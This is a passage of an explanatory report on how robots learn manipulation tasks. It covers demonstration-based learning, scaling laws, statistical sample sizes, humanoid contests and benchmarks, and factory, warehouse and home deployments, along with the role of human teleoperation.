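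The robot attempted each task twice, with the object in a new position, turned by up to 45 degrees and surrounded by 5 to 20 other objects. It succeeded in 78.25% of attempts. On 100 further tasks with objects it had never seen demonstrated, it succeeded in 68%. Unfamiliar objects therefore lowered the success rate by about ten percentage points, in addition to any effect of the new positions, although the mix of tasks also differed.

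Success rates exceeded 80% for tasks that tolerate small errors, such as wiping, stirring and placing. Plugs and small keys were much harder, because a replayed movement can't correct an error of a few millimetres. Cloth was also difficult, because the robot could not respond to how the fabric moved. About two-thirds of the failures came from choosing an unsuitable recording, outlining the object incorrectly or misjudging its position.

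In a smaller comparison, this method did better with three demonstrations per task than any neural-network alternative did with 50. But the most conventional alternative, a single policy for the whole movement, improved quickly between 10 and 50 demonstrations, and Dreczkowski and colleagues expect it to overtake this method with enough data. Each task involved only one interaction with one object, so folding the laundry and putting it away would be a chain of such tasks.

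The study's method greatly reduces the teaching people must do but does not eliminate it. At a minute per task, one person could show a robot several hundred simple tasks in a working day. The robot did not improve through its own attempts.

### New rooms and new tasks

A new room changes the lighting, the background and the height of the table all at once. In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, a Tsinghua team recorded demonstrations of four tasks in 32 places, with a different object in each place. The team collected more than 100 demonstrations per place for pouring water and positioning a computer mouse, and 50 per place for folding towels and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the demonstrations for the last two tasks in one afternoon. The team then tested the trained policies in eight new places with new objects. Success rates were 85% for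 pouring water, 92.5% for the mouse, 87.5% for the towels and 90% for the charger.

These results are impressive for so little data, but each policy could do only one task. Performance also varied between places. For pouring water, the standard deviation across the eight places was 19 percentage points, so a policy that averaged 85% could still do much worse in a particular kitchen.

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.7 model on many instructions in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each test consisted of three to six instructions towards a goal, such as tidying or wiping up a spill, and π0.7 clearly outperformed the company's earlier models. It also did better when the instructions contradicted patterns in the training data. In the training recordings, rubbish always went in the bin and dishes in a separate tub. A model that had merely memorised the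 scene would put everything in the usual place even when asked to do the reverse.

The best-known example of an entirely new task is loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. According to Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026), π0.7 succeeded in 5% of attempts without step-by-step guidance and in 95% when people guided it. The robot could evidently make most of the necessary movements but could not work out their order. It also could not complete a long job, such as making toast, from a single request.

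Physical Intelligence can turn this guidance into training data. A person talks the robot through the job, and the company then trains a higher-level policy to give the same instructions, so the robot can do the job without a coach. A human is still teaching the robot, but speaking a few sentences takes less skill and equipment than teleoperating two arms.

Generalist's later model, GEN-1.5, can work from a single physical demonstration. 华尔街见闻's *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that a person performs a task lasting 3 to 12 seconds with a pair of simple grippers. The robot then attempts the task with the objects in new positions, without any change to the model's parameters. In one example, the robot had learned to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush. It swept with a banana when given one instead of the brush. When it was given a dustpan, it used its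 other hand to push the blocks onto the pan, then tipped them into the bowl.

Generalist's experiment comes closer than most to the way a new kitchen assistant learns. The company compares the demonstration to a reminder of something the model can almost do already, which suggests that the method depends on similar movements in the pretraining data. It is also hard to know how new any task is to a model trained on half a million hours of human activity.

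### New robot bodies

A movement that one robot can copy may be impossible for another with a shorter arm or joints that bend in different places. *How to teach the same skill to different robots*, from the Swiss university EPFL, describes a 2026 *Science Robotics* study that deals with this problem mathematically. EPFL researchers used motion capture to record a person placing, pushing and throwing objects. They converted the recordings into general movement strategies and classified robot designs by how far their joints can move and which positions they must avoid. Their method, which they call "kinematic intelligence", adapts each strategy to a particular robot's limits.

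In the main experiment, a person pushed a wooden block off a conveyor belt, placed it on a table and threw it into a basket. Three different commercial robots then each reproduced one step of the sequence, and they still succeeded when the researchers reassigned the steps. EPFL calls the performance safe and reliable but gives no success rates. The method adapts a known movement to a new arm, but a robot would still need some other way to recognise an unfamiliar object and choose what to do with it.

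Large models can learn part of this conversion from data. Physical Intelligence had its model π0.7 fold a T-shirt with a pair of industrial arms, although its training data included no folding with those arms. They are longer and heavier than most of the arms in the training data and have to approach the table differently. The robot performed about as well as expert teleoperators did on their first attempts with it. The operators' experience folding shirts made this a demanding comparison, but people generally improve after a few tries.

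Google DeepMind's models still need some examples for each new robot body. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the version designed to run on the robot itself adapts to a new body within hours, using fewer than 200 examples, even when its shape is very different.

Google DeepMind's larger model controls a whole humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced it in July, and Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* gives the company's own success rates. With one type of hand, the humanoid Apollo picked objects from a shelf in 76.3% of attempts, from a table in 68.4% and from the floor in 45.7%. With more dexterous hands, it succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but in only 36% of attempts to screw one in, 40% to close a zip-lock bag and 32% to use a dustpan.

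The same model did better on two fixed arms with simple grippers, reaching 89.6% on precise insertion and 78.9% on gathering tools into a kit. The tasks differ, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the body, but they suggest that results from arms can overstate what humanoids can do. In November 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a successor that Google DeepMind describes as more dexterous and reliable.

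### How error falls with more data and larger models

If robots improve predictably with more data, companies can estimate how much they need. Researchers often describe such improvement with a power law:

error = β × Xᵅ

X is the amount of data, β sets the starting level, and the exponent α is negative. Halving the error requires 2^(1/|α|) times as much data, which is four times as much when α is −0.5 and sixteen times as much when α is −0.25.

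In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, the Tsinghua team measured this directly on robots. Testers scored each attempt, and the error was the gap between the average score and a perfect 1. The error shrank roughly as a power law as the number of training places and objects grew. Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. With 32 places, each with its own object, performance levelled off at about 1,600 demonstrations, or 50 per place.

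For positioning a mouse, the policy scored 0.933 with 32 pairs of places and objects, 0.067 short of a perfect score. The team's fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 pairs. These two points imply a power-law exponent of about −0.53, so halving the error would take about 3.7 times as many pairs, or roughly 120 instead of 32. The 1,191 pairs would require nearly 60,000 demonstrations. At the pace of the team's one-afternoon collection, four people would need about 19 afternoons to record them.

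Nineteen afternoons is practical for one useful task, but the number of pairs needed rises steeply as errors become rarer. If the same curve held, a score of 0.999 would take about 95,000 pairs. The team fitted its curve to only six points, between 1 and 32 pairs, so even the prediction for 1,191 pairs extrapolates far beyond the data. *Physical AI* notes that some scaling trends in language models span more than seven orders of magnitude.

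Larger networks helped only in some parts of the system. In the water-pouring task, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.81 to 0.90 as the Tsinghua team enlarged the vision network. As the team enlarged the network that generates movements, the scores were 0.88, 0.90 and 0.83, so the largest version did worst.

Companies have used far more data, but many of their curves show how closely a model predicts recorded actions. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 hours of recordings and finds that prediction error falls as data increases and as models grow from 2 billion to 10 billion parameters. In a 2025 company blog post that was not peer reviewed, Generalist reported a power law from more than 270,000 hours of data and found that small models stopped improving. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims the "first true scaling law in robotics", based on more than a million hours of first-person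 video recorded by people.

Lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will perform better. The Tsinghua team found that error on held-out recordings often failed to track real-world performance, so it relied on testers' scores. A policy may predict the long, easy stretches of a movement almost perfectly and still miss at the moment of contact. *Mind to Hand* (2025) also fits a scaling curve to prediction error, but finds that policies trained without varied images do poorly when the lighting or viewpoint changes.

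Some evidence links larger datasets to better performance on physical robots. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) reports that performance in real-world tests improved with more data for a model trained on about 20,000 hours of data from nine types of robot. World models also improve predictably with scale. *RoboJEPA* (2026) fits curves to the errors of models with between 22 million and 2 billion parameters and uses them to predict the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The best curve, whose exponent can change as computing power grows, predicted these errors two to three times more accurately than an ordinary power law.

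None of these results gives a single scaling exponent for robot skill. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) notes that most scaling research has looked at breadth, such as coping with more objects and places. The paper studies high-precision handling separately. Raising the success rate from 90% to 95% may take a very different amount of data for placing a mouse than for threading a screw.

*Teach and Grow* (2026) observes that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before deployment, the variety of training data, or extra computation during a single attempt. They don't describe a deployed robot that turns each new experience into a lasting skill and then learns the next task more easily. A scaling law for self-teaching robots would show how learning improves with the robot's own experience while human help stays constant or falls.

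### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. Its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of trials, could be quite different. A standard 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible values:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the interval runs from 70% to 97%. A second policy with 14 successes in 20 has an interval from 48% to 85%. The first policy's observed success rate is 20 percentage points higher, but a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

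With the usual standards of 80% power and a 5% significance level, 20 trials per policy are enough to distinguish a true success rate of 90% from one of 50%. Distinguishing 90% from 70% takes about 62 trials per policy, and 90% from 80% about 200. The same formula gives these intervals for some of the best-documented experiments:

| Experiment | Trials | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
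| Demonstrated tasks, Dreczkowski and colleagues | 2,000 | 78.25% | 76% to 80% |
| Tasks with new objects, Dreczkowski and colleagues | 200 | 68% | 61% to 74% |
| Unplugging a charger in new places, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* | At least 40 | 90% | 77% to 96%, for 40 trials |
| Packaging a phone, *Learning from Fleet Experience* | 120 | 98.3% | 94% to 99.5% |

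The intervals assume independent trials. Five attempts in the same kitchen share the same lighting and table, so the real uncertainty for the charger is probably larger.

The 1,000-task study has enough trials to estimate its overall success rates well, but two attempts per task are too few to estimate the rate for any single task precisely. Even two successes out of two are compatible with a true rate of 34%. When Dreczkowski and colleagues compared individual methods, they ran 36 trials per method on demonstrated tasks and 24 on new objects, for each amount of data. That is enough to detect large differences between methods but not small ones. The researchers report the confidence intervals.

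The Tsinghua team used at least 40 trials per policy, which falls short of the 62 needed to distinguish a 90% success rate from a 70% one. But its scores give partial credit for each step, so they carry more information than a pass or fail. Testers also ran several policies in random order from identical starting positions, which reduces the risk of favouring one. The 120 attempts per policy in the 96-robot experiment were more than enough to detect its largest improvement, from 25 failures to 2.

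Google DeepMind's five success rates with dexterous hands are all multiples of 4%, which is consistent with 25 attempts at each task. If so, the 95% confidence interval is 20% to 55% for screwing in a light bulb and 75% to 98% for unscrewing one. The difference between the two tasks is real, but the 36% success rate for screwing in a bulb is only a rough estimate.

Bai reports that GEN-1 folded more than 200 boxes in a row without help. If Generalist didn't pick that run from several, it would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.5%. Showing with the same confidence that a robot fails less than once in a thousand attempts would take about 3,000 consecutive successes.

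## Public contests and independent tests of robots

Developers measured most of the success rates in these experiments themselves. They also chose the tasks, objects and room, so they could favour what their robot already did well. A modest score in an outside test can therefore be better evidence of ability than a high score from a company's own laboratory.

Developers have the most freedom to choose what people see when they release a video. A robot that succeeds in one of every ten attempts, on average, has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 takes. Viewers also can't tell whether the robot practised for weeks with the same table and cup.

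### The Humanoid Olympic Games

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson challenged robot makers in September 2025 to complete 15 household tasks, and filmed himself doing each one. An entry had to be an uncut video, at normal speed, of a general-purpose robot working autonomously. The robot could have wheels instead of legs and take up to ten times as long as Holson did. The first robot to complete a task won the medal for it.

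Holson chose tasks that he thought existing methods could not handle. Robots that copied demonstrations could fold towels, which needs only a simple grip, little force and a precision of a few centimetres. He expected that spreading peanut butter would require a sense of force and that using a key would require nimble fingers. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that he expected robots to win some bronze medals within two months, most silver and gold medals in the six months after that, and the hardest medals after a year or a year and a half.

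IHMC Robotics won the first medal in October, when its robot went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. In December, Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) presented robots doing most of the other tasks. Sunday Robotics completed the sock-rolling task.

| Event | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Push door with a round knob: IHMC Robotics | Self-closing push door: no entry reported | Self-closing pull door: Physical Intelligence |
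| Laundry | Fold an inside-out T-shirt: Physical Intelligence | Turn a sock inside out: Physical Intelligence | Hang and button a dress shirt: not completed |
| Tools | Clean a window: Physical Intelligence | Make a peanut butter sandwich: Physical Intelligence | Unlock a lock with a key: Physical Intelligence |
| Fingertips | Roll matched socks: Sunday Robotics | Use a dog-waste bag: Physical Intelligence | Peel an orange by hand: completed only with a tool |
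| Wet jobs | Wipe a counter: Physical Intelligence | Clean peanut butter off the gripper: Physical Intelligence | Wash a greasy pan: Physical Intelligence |

Scientific American credits Physical Intelligence with 11 of the 15 tasks. That total seems to include the orange, which the company doesn't count because the robot used a metal tool. In smaller departures from the rules, the robot picked the key up from a table, whereas Holson had wanted someone to drop a keyring into its grip, and some of the robots were fixed in place. The company's robot couldn't do the dress shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Holson had estimated that this task was 3 to 10 years away, so he may still be right about it.

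The robots had two-fingered grippers and no force sensors. Holson explains that a wrist camera shows the rubber fingertips bending and the knife pressing into the bread, and the policy can infer the force from those images. This result weakens the argument that robots need human-like hands and a sense of touch to do delicate housework.

A single filmed success is weak evidence of reliability. Physical Intelligence reports an average success rate of 52%, and an average score of 72% with partial credit for incomplete attempts. A robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five filmed attempts, but it would fail at a daily task about every other day. The company says it did not try to maximise reliability, and that its reinforcement learning methods might have raised these figures.

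The robots did not teach themselves either. According to Holson, people typically teleoperate a robot through a task hundreds of times to train it. For most tasks, Physical Intelligence collected less than nine hours of data, which it used to adapt a model already trained on many other robot tasks. A comparison model without that earlier robot training completed none of the tasks and averaged 9% progress. Broad pretraining thus made each new task much easier for people to teach.

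Holson warns that the robot might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. He estimates that each step towards coping with such changes takes about ten times as much data. Even so, he shortened his forecast for home robots because of the results. He has since issued a harder set of tasks, and nobody appears to have published results for them. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, a robotics newsletter, describes plans for new humanoid challenges at a research conference in December 2026, with help from the US standards agency NIST.

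### Robot races

The organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing run the trials themselves, in front of spectators. The first Games, in August 2025, had 280 teams. The second, a year later, had 666 teams from 16 countries, with 2,056 robots and 51 events, according to *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Beijing also holds a half marathon for humanoids each April. iRunFar's *Human Half-Marathon World Record Zapped by Humanoid Robot* (2026) gives the winning time in both years, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* (2026) lists the human track records.

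| Race | Best robot, 2025 | Best autonomous robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 metres | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half marathon | About 2 h 40 min, by remote control | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

The rules on autonomy became stricter between the two Games. The Robot Report noted that operators steered many of the 2025 competitors with a joystick or tablet. For 2026, organisers banned remote control in the 400 and 1,500 metres, according to BBC Science Focus' *Robots just held their own (very chaotic) athletic games* (2026). The ban makes the improvement in those races more impressive.

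In the 2026 Beijing half marathon, about 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. CGTN (2026) reports that organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. The fastest robot, a remote-controlled one from the phone maker Honor, finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. Its adjusted time was almost 58 minutes, so Honor's autonomous robot won. China Daily's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon* adds that the winner hit a barricade and fell in the final sprint, and continued only after staff had adjusted it. A year earlier, only 6 of 21 robots finished the race.

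The rules still allowed remote control for jumping in 2026. The best standing high jump rose from 0.96 metres to 3.40 metres in a year. The human high-jump record of 2.45 metres is for a different event, in which athletes take a run-up that helps them jump higher.

These times mostly reflect strong motors, low weight and good balance. A sprinting robot runs in a flat, marked lane, picks nothing up and makes almost no decisions. Simulation also teaches balance on predictable ground better than it teaches any other skill. Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at the investment fund RoboStrategy, told Live Science that the sprinters had no wrists or hands and fewer joints in their shoulders, elbows, hips and ankles. He called them "barely humanoid". AP's *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) reports that several of them, including the champion, crashed into a padded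 barrier after the finish, and that staff sprayed some of the fallen machines with fire extinguishers.

A robot that outruns Usain Bolt may have no other skills. People can safely assume that a human sprinter can also open a door, follow a conversation and tie a shoelace, but Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor of robotics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive* that they wrongly extend this assumption to machines.

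Football and table tennis, which robots also had to play autonomously in 2026, demand more because the robot has to track a moving ball and respond to its opponents' unscripted movements. But the playing area, the ball and the aim of the game stay the same, so these sports still test a fairly narrow set of skills.

### Housework, hotels and firefighting

The 2026 Games also included 21 events based on practical work. Gizmodo (2026) reports that a robot generally earned full credit for a task it completed autonomously and half credit for one completed under remote control. This scoring makes the results easier to interpret than a video, although a robot that finished in the top three could still have had some human control.

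In the household event, 38 teams competed in a furnished flat. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a score out of 300: 75 points for tidying the living room, 100 for folding clothes, and 125 for washing and hanging laundry. At some point a voice told the robot that a parcel had arrived, and it had to stop, bring the parcel in and resume the chore. Judges deducted points for collisions and dropped items, and if a person intervened even once, the whole run counted as remote-controlled.

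The Chinese company Galbot won the household, restaurant and retail events. Its founder, Wang He, told Global Times that the robots worked fully autonomously and that the household run lasted more than 20 minutes. A run that long is much harder than a single fold or grasp because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. A gold medal shows that Galbot beat the other teams, but not how much of the work its robot would get right in another flat. Wang said that success rates may fall with unfamiliar objects or surroundings.

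In the firefighting event, held at a real fire station, robots had 30 minutes to identify two hazardous substances, close three valves and put out a fire. Only three of the 12 teams competing on one day finished, according to Global Times' *23 humanoid robot teams compete in rescue missions at 2nd WHRG* (2026). Rain and changing light interfered with the robots' vision. One of the successful robots needed two tries to aim the extinguisher and was slower than human firefighters. A team with a Tiangong robot, from the same family as the record-breaking sprinter, completed one of the three tasks.

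Some of the machines in the practical events had wheels. One developer entered a wheeled robot with a torso that slides up and down to reach both a towel rail and the floor of a bedside cabinet. By the stricter definitions, such a machine is a mobile manipulator, not a humanoid.

Jonathan Roberts, a robotics professor at Queensland University of Technology, considers these events a better guide to useful robots than the sprints. When a cable is at the wrong angle or a package shifts, the robot has to detect the problem and find another way to do the task. He thinks sending people to the Moon is more straightforward than building a humanoid that can reliably load and unload a dishwasher.

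### Shared benchmarks

Contests happen once a year and rarely publish success rates. Researchers also use shared benchmarks, in which different groups test their policies on the same tasks with the same scoring.

The 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, run by Stanford University, used 50 long household tasks in simulation. According to Stanford's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the winning policy completed 12.4% of held-out test attempts in full. The leaderboard ranks policies by Q-score, which gives partial credit for each part of the goal. If a robot has to put four cups in a cupboard and manages three, it scores 0.75 for that attempt, but the attempt doesn't count as completed in full. The winner's Q-score was about 0.26.

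The demonstrations allow a rough comparison with humans. People recorded them by teleoperating the simulated robot through the tasks, so the robot's body was evidently capable of the work, and the policy was the weak point. The winner, Robot Learning Collective, was an independent group that used donated computing. Larger companies might have scored higher if they had entered.

For 2026, Stanford doubled the number of tasks to 100, added new scenes and said it would announce the winners on 4 November. A higher winning score than in 2025 would not by itself prove that robots had improved, because the new tasks may be easier or harder on average. The 2026 rules make cheating harder by basing final rankings on hidden versions of the tasks, allowing one attempt at each version, and forbidding teams from combining their best attempts from several runs (Stanford, 2026).

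*RoboArena* (2025) describes a benchmark that uses real robots. Evaluators at several institutions use the same type of robot arm but choose their own tasks and surroundings. For each task, they run two policies without knowing which is which, then judge which did better. A program combines these comparisons into one ranking. Since nobody fixes the tasks in advance, developers can't train for them specifically.

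However, the ranking is only relative. On the usual Elo scale, also used in chess, a policy with a 200-point lead should win about 76% of comparisons. It could do so while failing at most of the tasks, if its rival failed even more often. The ranking also depends on volunteers. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams did not complete the evaluations they had agreed to. RoboArena now marks policies with few trials, including one from the Chinese start-up Spirit that was competing for first place.

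RoboLab, a 2026 benchmark from Nvidia, measures success rates in simulation. Nvidia finds that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which suggests that the simulated tests reflect real differences between policies. Physical Intelligence's early model π0, from 2024, ranks 20th. It succeeded in 27 of 420 trials (6.4%) on one group of tests and 1 of 220 (0.5%) on another. The policy in 17th place succeeded in 26.7% of trials on the first group and 15% on the second. Because every policy faced the same tests, this is fairly good evidence of rapid progress since 2024, from a very low starting point.

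### Preparing for a known test

Robots have improved fastest when developers knew the exact task in advance. The best 100-metre time fell by 60% in a year, and most of Holson's tasks took about three months. Scores have been much lower on tests with many steps in sequence or conditions that developers could not rehearse, as in the firefighting event and the BEHAVIOR Challenge.

If a company can teach a robot a new chore with nine hours of demonstrations, it could teach many chores in a few years. But that progress would come from human teaching. These contests and benchmarks don't limit how much teaching a robot receives beforehand, so their scores don't distinguish a robot that learned a task by itself from one that copied a thousand demonstrations.

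The practical events at the Games lasted 30 minutes at most, which is too short to show how often a robot would break down or need help over months of work. The surprise parcel came closest to testing how a robot handles something new, although the teams could practise receiving parcels. No contest or benchmark described here compared how quickly robots and human beginners learn an unfamiliar job.

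## Robots at work and the pace of production

Contest runs last half an hour at most, but a factory shift lasts eight or ten hours, and the robot has to work again the next day. By late 2026, humanoids had worked for months at several factories and warehouses, mostly moving parts and boxes. Nearly all the published figures come from the companies that make or use the robots, and these companies usually don't report how often a person had to step in.

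### Factories and warehouses

At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, a robot called Figure 02 spent 11 months picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them on a fixture, where other robots welded them. Figure, the company that makes the robot, reports in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that it worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays, ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts, with a tolerance of 5 millimetres. The forearm broke down more often than any other part, so Figure redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model.

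Figure aimed for its robot to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, to load all three correctly in more than 99% of cycles, and to finish each shift without a person pausing or resetting it. Figure gives no results for these targets, but its totals allow a rough estimate of speed. Loading 90,000 parts takes 30,000 cycles, so the robot averaged one cycle per 150 seconds of runtime. It may still have met the 84-second target, since the runtime could include tests and waits for the next car.

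BMW considers the pilot a success. Writing for the company in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, Torka says humanoids can safely do precise, repeatable work under real production conditions, but gives no robot count, speed or intervention rate. BMW announced a second project on 25 June 2026, according to eWeek's *BMW’s Humanoid Robot Push Tests the IT Backbone Behind Factory AI* (2026). In this project, the newer Figure 03 takes unsorted parts out of large containers and arranges them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This is harder than loading a fixture because the parts shift in transit. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that the robot runs for four to five hours before a second one must take over while it charges. BMW gives no target for how many robots it might use.

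The most informative numbers come from ZhaoFeng, a Chinese wheel-bearing manufacturer that uses 15 Kuavo humanoids from Leju Robotics to load and unload parts. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports a success rate above 98% and a loading time of 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 seconds for a skilled worker. In a year, the robots ran for about 1,000 hours and handled just over 60,000 parts.

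A skilled worker who takes 15 seconds per part could load 60,000 parts in 250 hours, a little over six working weeks. If the 1,000 hours are the total for all 15 robots, each ran for less than 70 hours in the year. If each robot ran for 1,000 hours, it handled about four parts an hour. Either way, the robots did far less than 15 workers would have done. A slow robot could in principle make up for its slowness by working longer. At 40 seconds a part and 20 hours a day, it would load 1,800 parts, nearly as many as a skilled worker loads in eight hours.

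The ZhaoFeng robots also needed a lot of preparation. At first they couldn't hold the parts steadily, so engineers put them through about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice while adjusting the grip force and the models. The engineers then had to keep adding data to deal with oil stains, changing light and people walking past. A fixed robot arm can complete a similar cycle in 10 seconds, so humanoids mainly appeal to smaller factories that often switch products. City News Service reports that humanoids are unlikely to take on more technical car-making jobs, such as fitting wiring harnesses, for at least eight years.

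Digit, which walks on bird-like legs and carries plastic crates, has the longest record of any humanoid robot in warehouses. Its maker, Agility Robotics (2026), says that Digit has moved more than 100,000 crates at a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO since June 2024. GXO, which operates more than 1,000 sites, plans to use Digit at two more of them from early 2027. Báo Mới's *GXO mở rộng robot hình người Digit tới hai kho tại Mỹ* (2026) notes that the companies don't disclose the number of robots, the value of the contract or the labour saved.

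Agility Robotics' Digit has run for more than 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, according to Quartz (2026). New Market Pitch's *Agility Digit Deployment Tracker (2026)* estimates that about 75 Digits are installed worldwide, with a range of 40 to 150, a rough figure from a firm that sells market research. The business is still tiny. The company's stock-market filing lists sales of $1.8 million in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026).

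Agility Robotics' current Digit robots work in areas separated from people and run for two minutes for each minute of charging, so each robot can work for at most two-thirds of the day. *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* announces a model that should raise this ratio to ten to one and work near people without barriers. If it performs as described, it will remove two practical limits on Digit's warehouse work, although neither has much to do with intelligence.

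| Deployment | Task | Robots | Running time | Speed | Intervention rate | Source of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 02 at BMW | Loading sheet metal | Not disclosed | Over 1,250 hours | Target of 84 s for three parts; result not disclosed | Not disclosed | Figure, BMW |
| Digit at GXO, Georgia | Moving totes | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for this site | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Agility, GXO |
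| Kuavo at ZhaoFeng | Loading and unloading parts | 15 | About 1,000 hours | 35 to 40 s, against 15 s for a skilled worker | Not disclosed | City News Service |

Companies have announced much larger projects. GXO may take up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The British company Humanoid plans to install 1,000 to 2,000 robots at the German supplier Schaeffler's factories by 2032. Reuters' *Humanoid to deploy up to 2,000 robots at Schaeffler plants* (2026) reports that the first will start handling boxes in December 2026.

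Tesla has much less of a public record. Owens (2026) reports in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* that the company had started "early production" of its Optimus humanoid by October 2026 and plans to ship it to customers in 2027, at first for industrial work. Outside customers therefore have not yet tested how well it works.

### How reliability falls over a long job

A 98% success rate can be good enough at ZhaoFeng because handling each part is a separate job. If a robot drops a part, somebody can pick it up and the next cycle is unaffected. Housework and repairs, by contrast, consist of many steps that depend on one another.

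If a job has n steps, each with the same probability p of success, and the errors are independent, the chance of completing the whole job is

P = pⁿ

A robot with a 99% success rate per step would complete a 100-step job only about 37% of the time, and one with a 98% rate only about 13%. To complete the job 95% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99.95% per step, or one error in roughly 2,000 steps.

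This calculation assumes that every error ruins the job, but people drop things all the time and simply pick them up. Suppose a robot can notice and undo a share r of its errors, and then gets one more try at that step. The formula becomes

P = [p + (1 − p)rp]ⁿ

If a robot is 99% reliable on each of 100 steps, its chance of finishing the job rises from 37% to about 60% if it can undo half of its errors, to 90% if it can undo nine-tenths, and to 99% if it can undo all of them. Allowing more than one retry makes little difference. With nine-tenths of errors reversible, even unlimited retries leave the figure at about 90%, because nearly all the remaining failures come from errors that can't be undone, such as broken glasses. To reach 95% on the whole job, the robot would need to recover from about 96% of its mistakes.

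Figure's targets at BMW also depend on the robot's ability to recover from mistakes. A ten-hour shift has room for about 428 cycles of 84 seconds, so a robot that loaded parts correctly in 99% of cycles would still make about four mistakes a shift. It would have to correct those mistakes itself to avoid any human intervention.

The steps in a real job also vary widely in difficulty. A 100-step job in which 99 steps always work and one works 37% of the time succeeds about as often as a job in which each of the 100 steps works 99% of the time. The first job is probably much easier to improve, though, because engineers can have the robot practise the one weak step, as Physical Intelligence did with the last few millimetres of driving a screw.

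### Homes and remote operators

Homes are a hard test of reliability because the jobs are long and every house is different. Figure tested its robots on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had never seen. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that, in Figure's own results, the robots completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour.

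If each of those tasks had 20 equally difficult steps, the improvement from 9% to 56% would mean that the success rate per step rose from about 89% to 97%. Reaching 95% on the whole task would then require about 99.7% per step, or roughly one-eleventh as many errors. Making the bed in unfamiliar homes on slightly more than half of attempts is a large improvement, but few people would buy a robot that fails so often.

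A company can sell a robot before it is reliable by having a person control it when necessary. 1X does this openly with NEO, a soft-bodied humanoid that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners' robots will be able to do only basic tasks by themselves. For anything else, owners can book a session in which a 1X employee in the United States controls the robot using a virtual-reality headset and the robot's cameras. Lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. Owners can also control the robot themselves through a phone app and a headset.

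Even with a person in control, NEO was slow in an early press test. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A human supplied the intelligence, so these problems must have come from the robot's body, the controls or the operator's limited view. Some of these would also limit a better AI program.

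BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* suggests that NEO probably can't do any task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. NEO's maker hopes to change that by training it on the recorded sessions. BGR adds that Unitree also tells customers most tasks will need teleoperation at first, so that the robots can learn.

Data-collection centres gather the same kind of recordings without serving customers. Operators spend whole shifts controlling robots in mock kitchens, shops or factory stations, repeating a task with different objects. A centre can produce thousands of hours of robot activity in which the robots make no decisions. Operating hours are therefore poor evidence of autonomy unless the company states whether people were controlling the robots.

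An operator can also help without onlookers noticing. While a robot puts dishes away, someone might take over for two seconds as it grips a glass, choose which cupboard it opens, or tell it that it has missed a plate. At Tesla's event in October 2024, people remotely controlled part of what the Optimus robots did as they poured drinks and chatted with guests. According to Smartmania, Musk did not mention this on stage.

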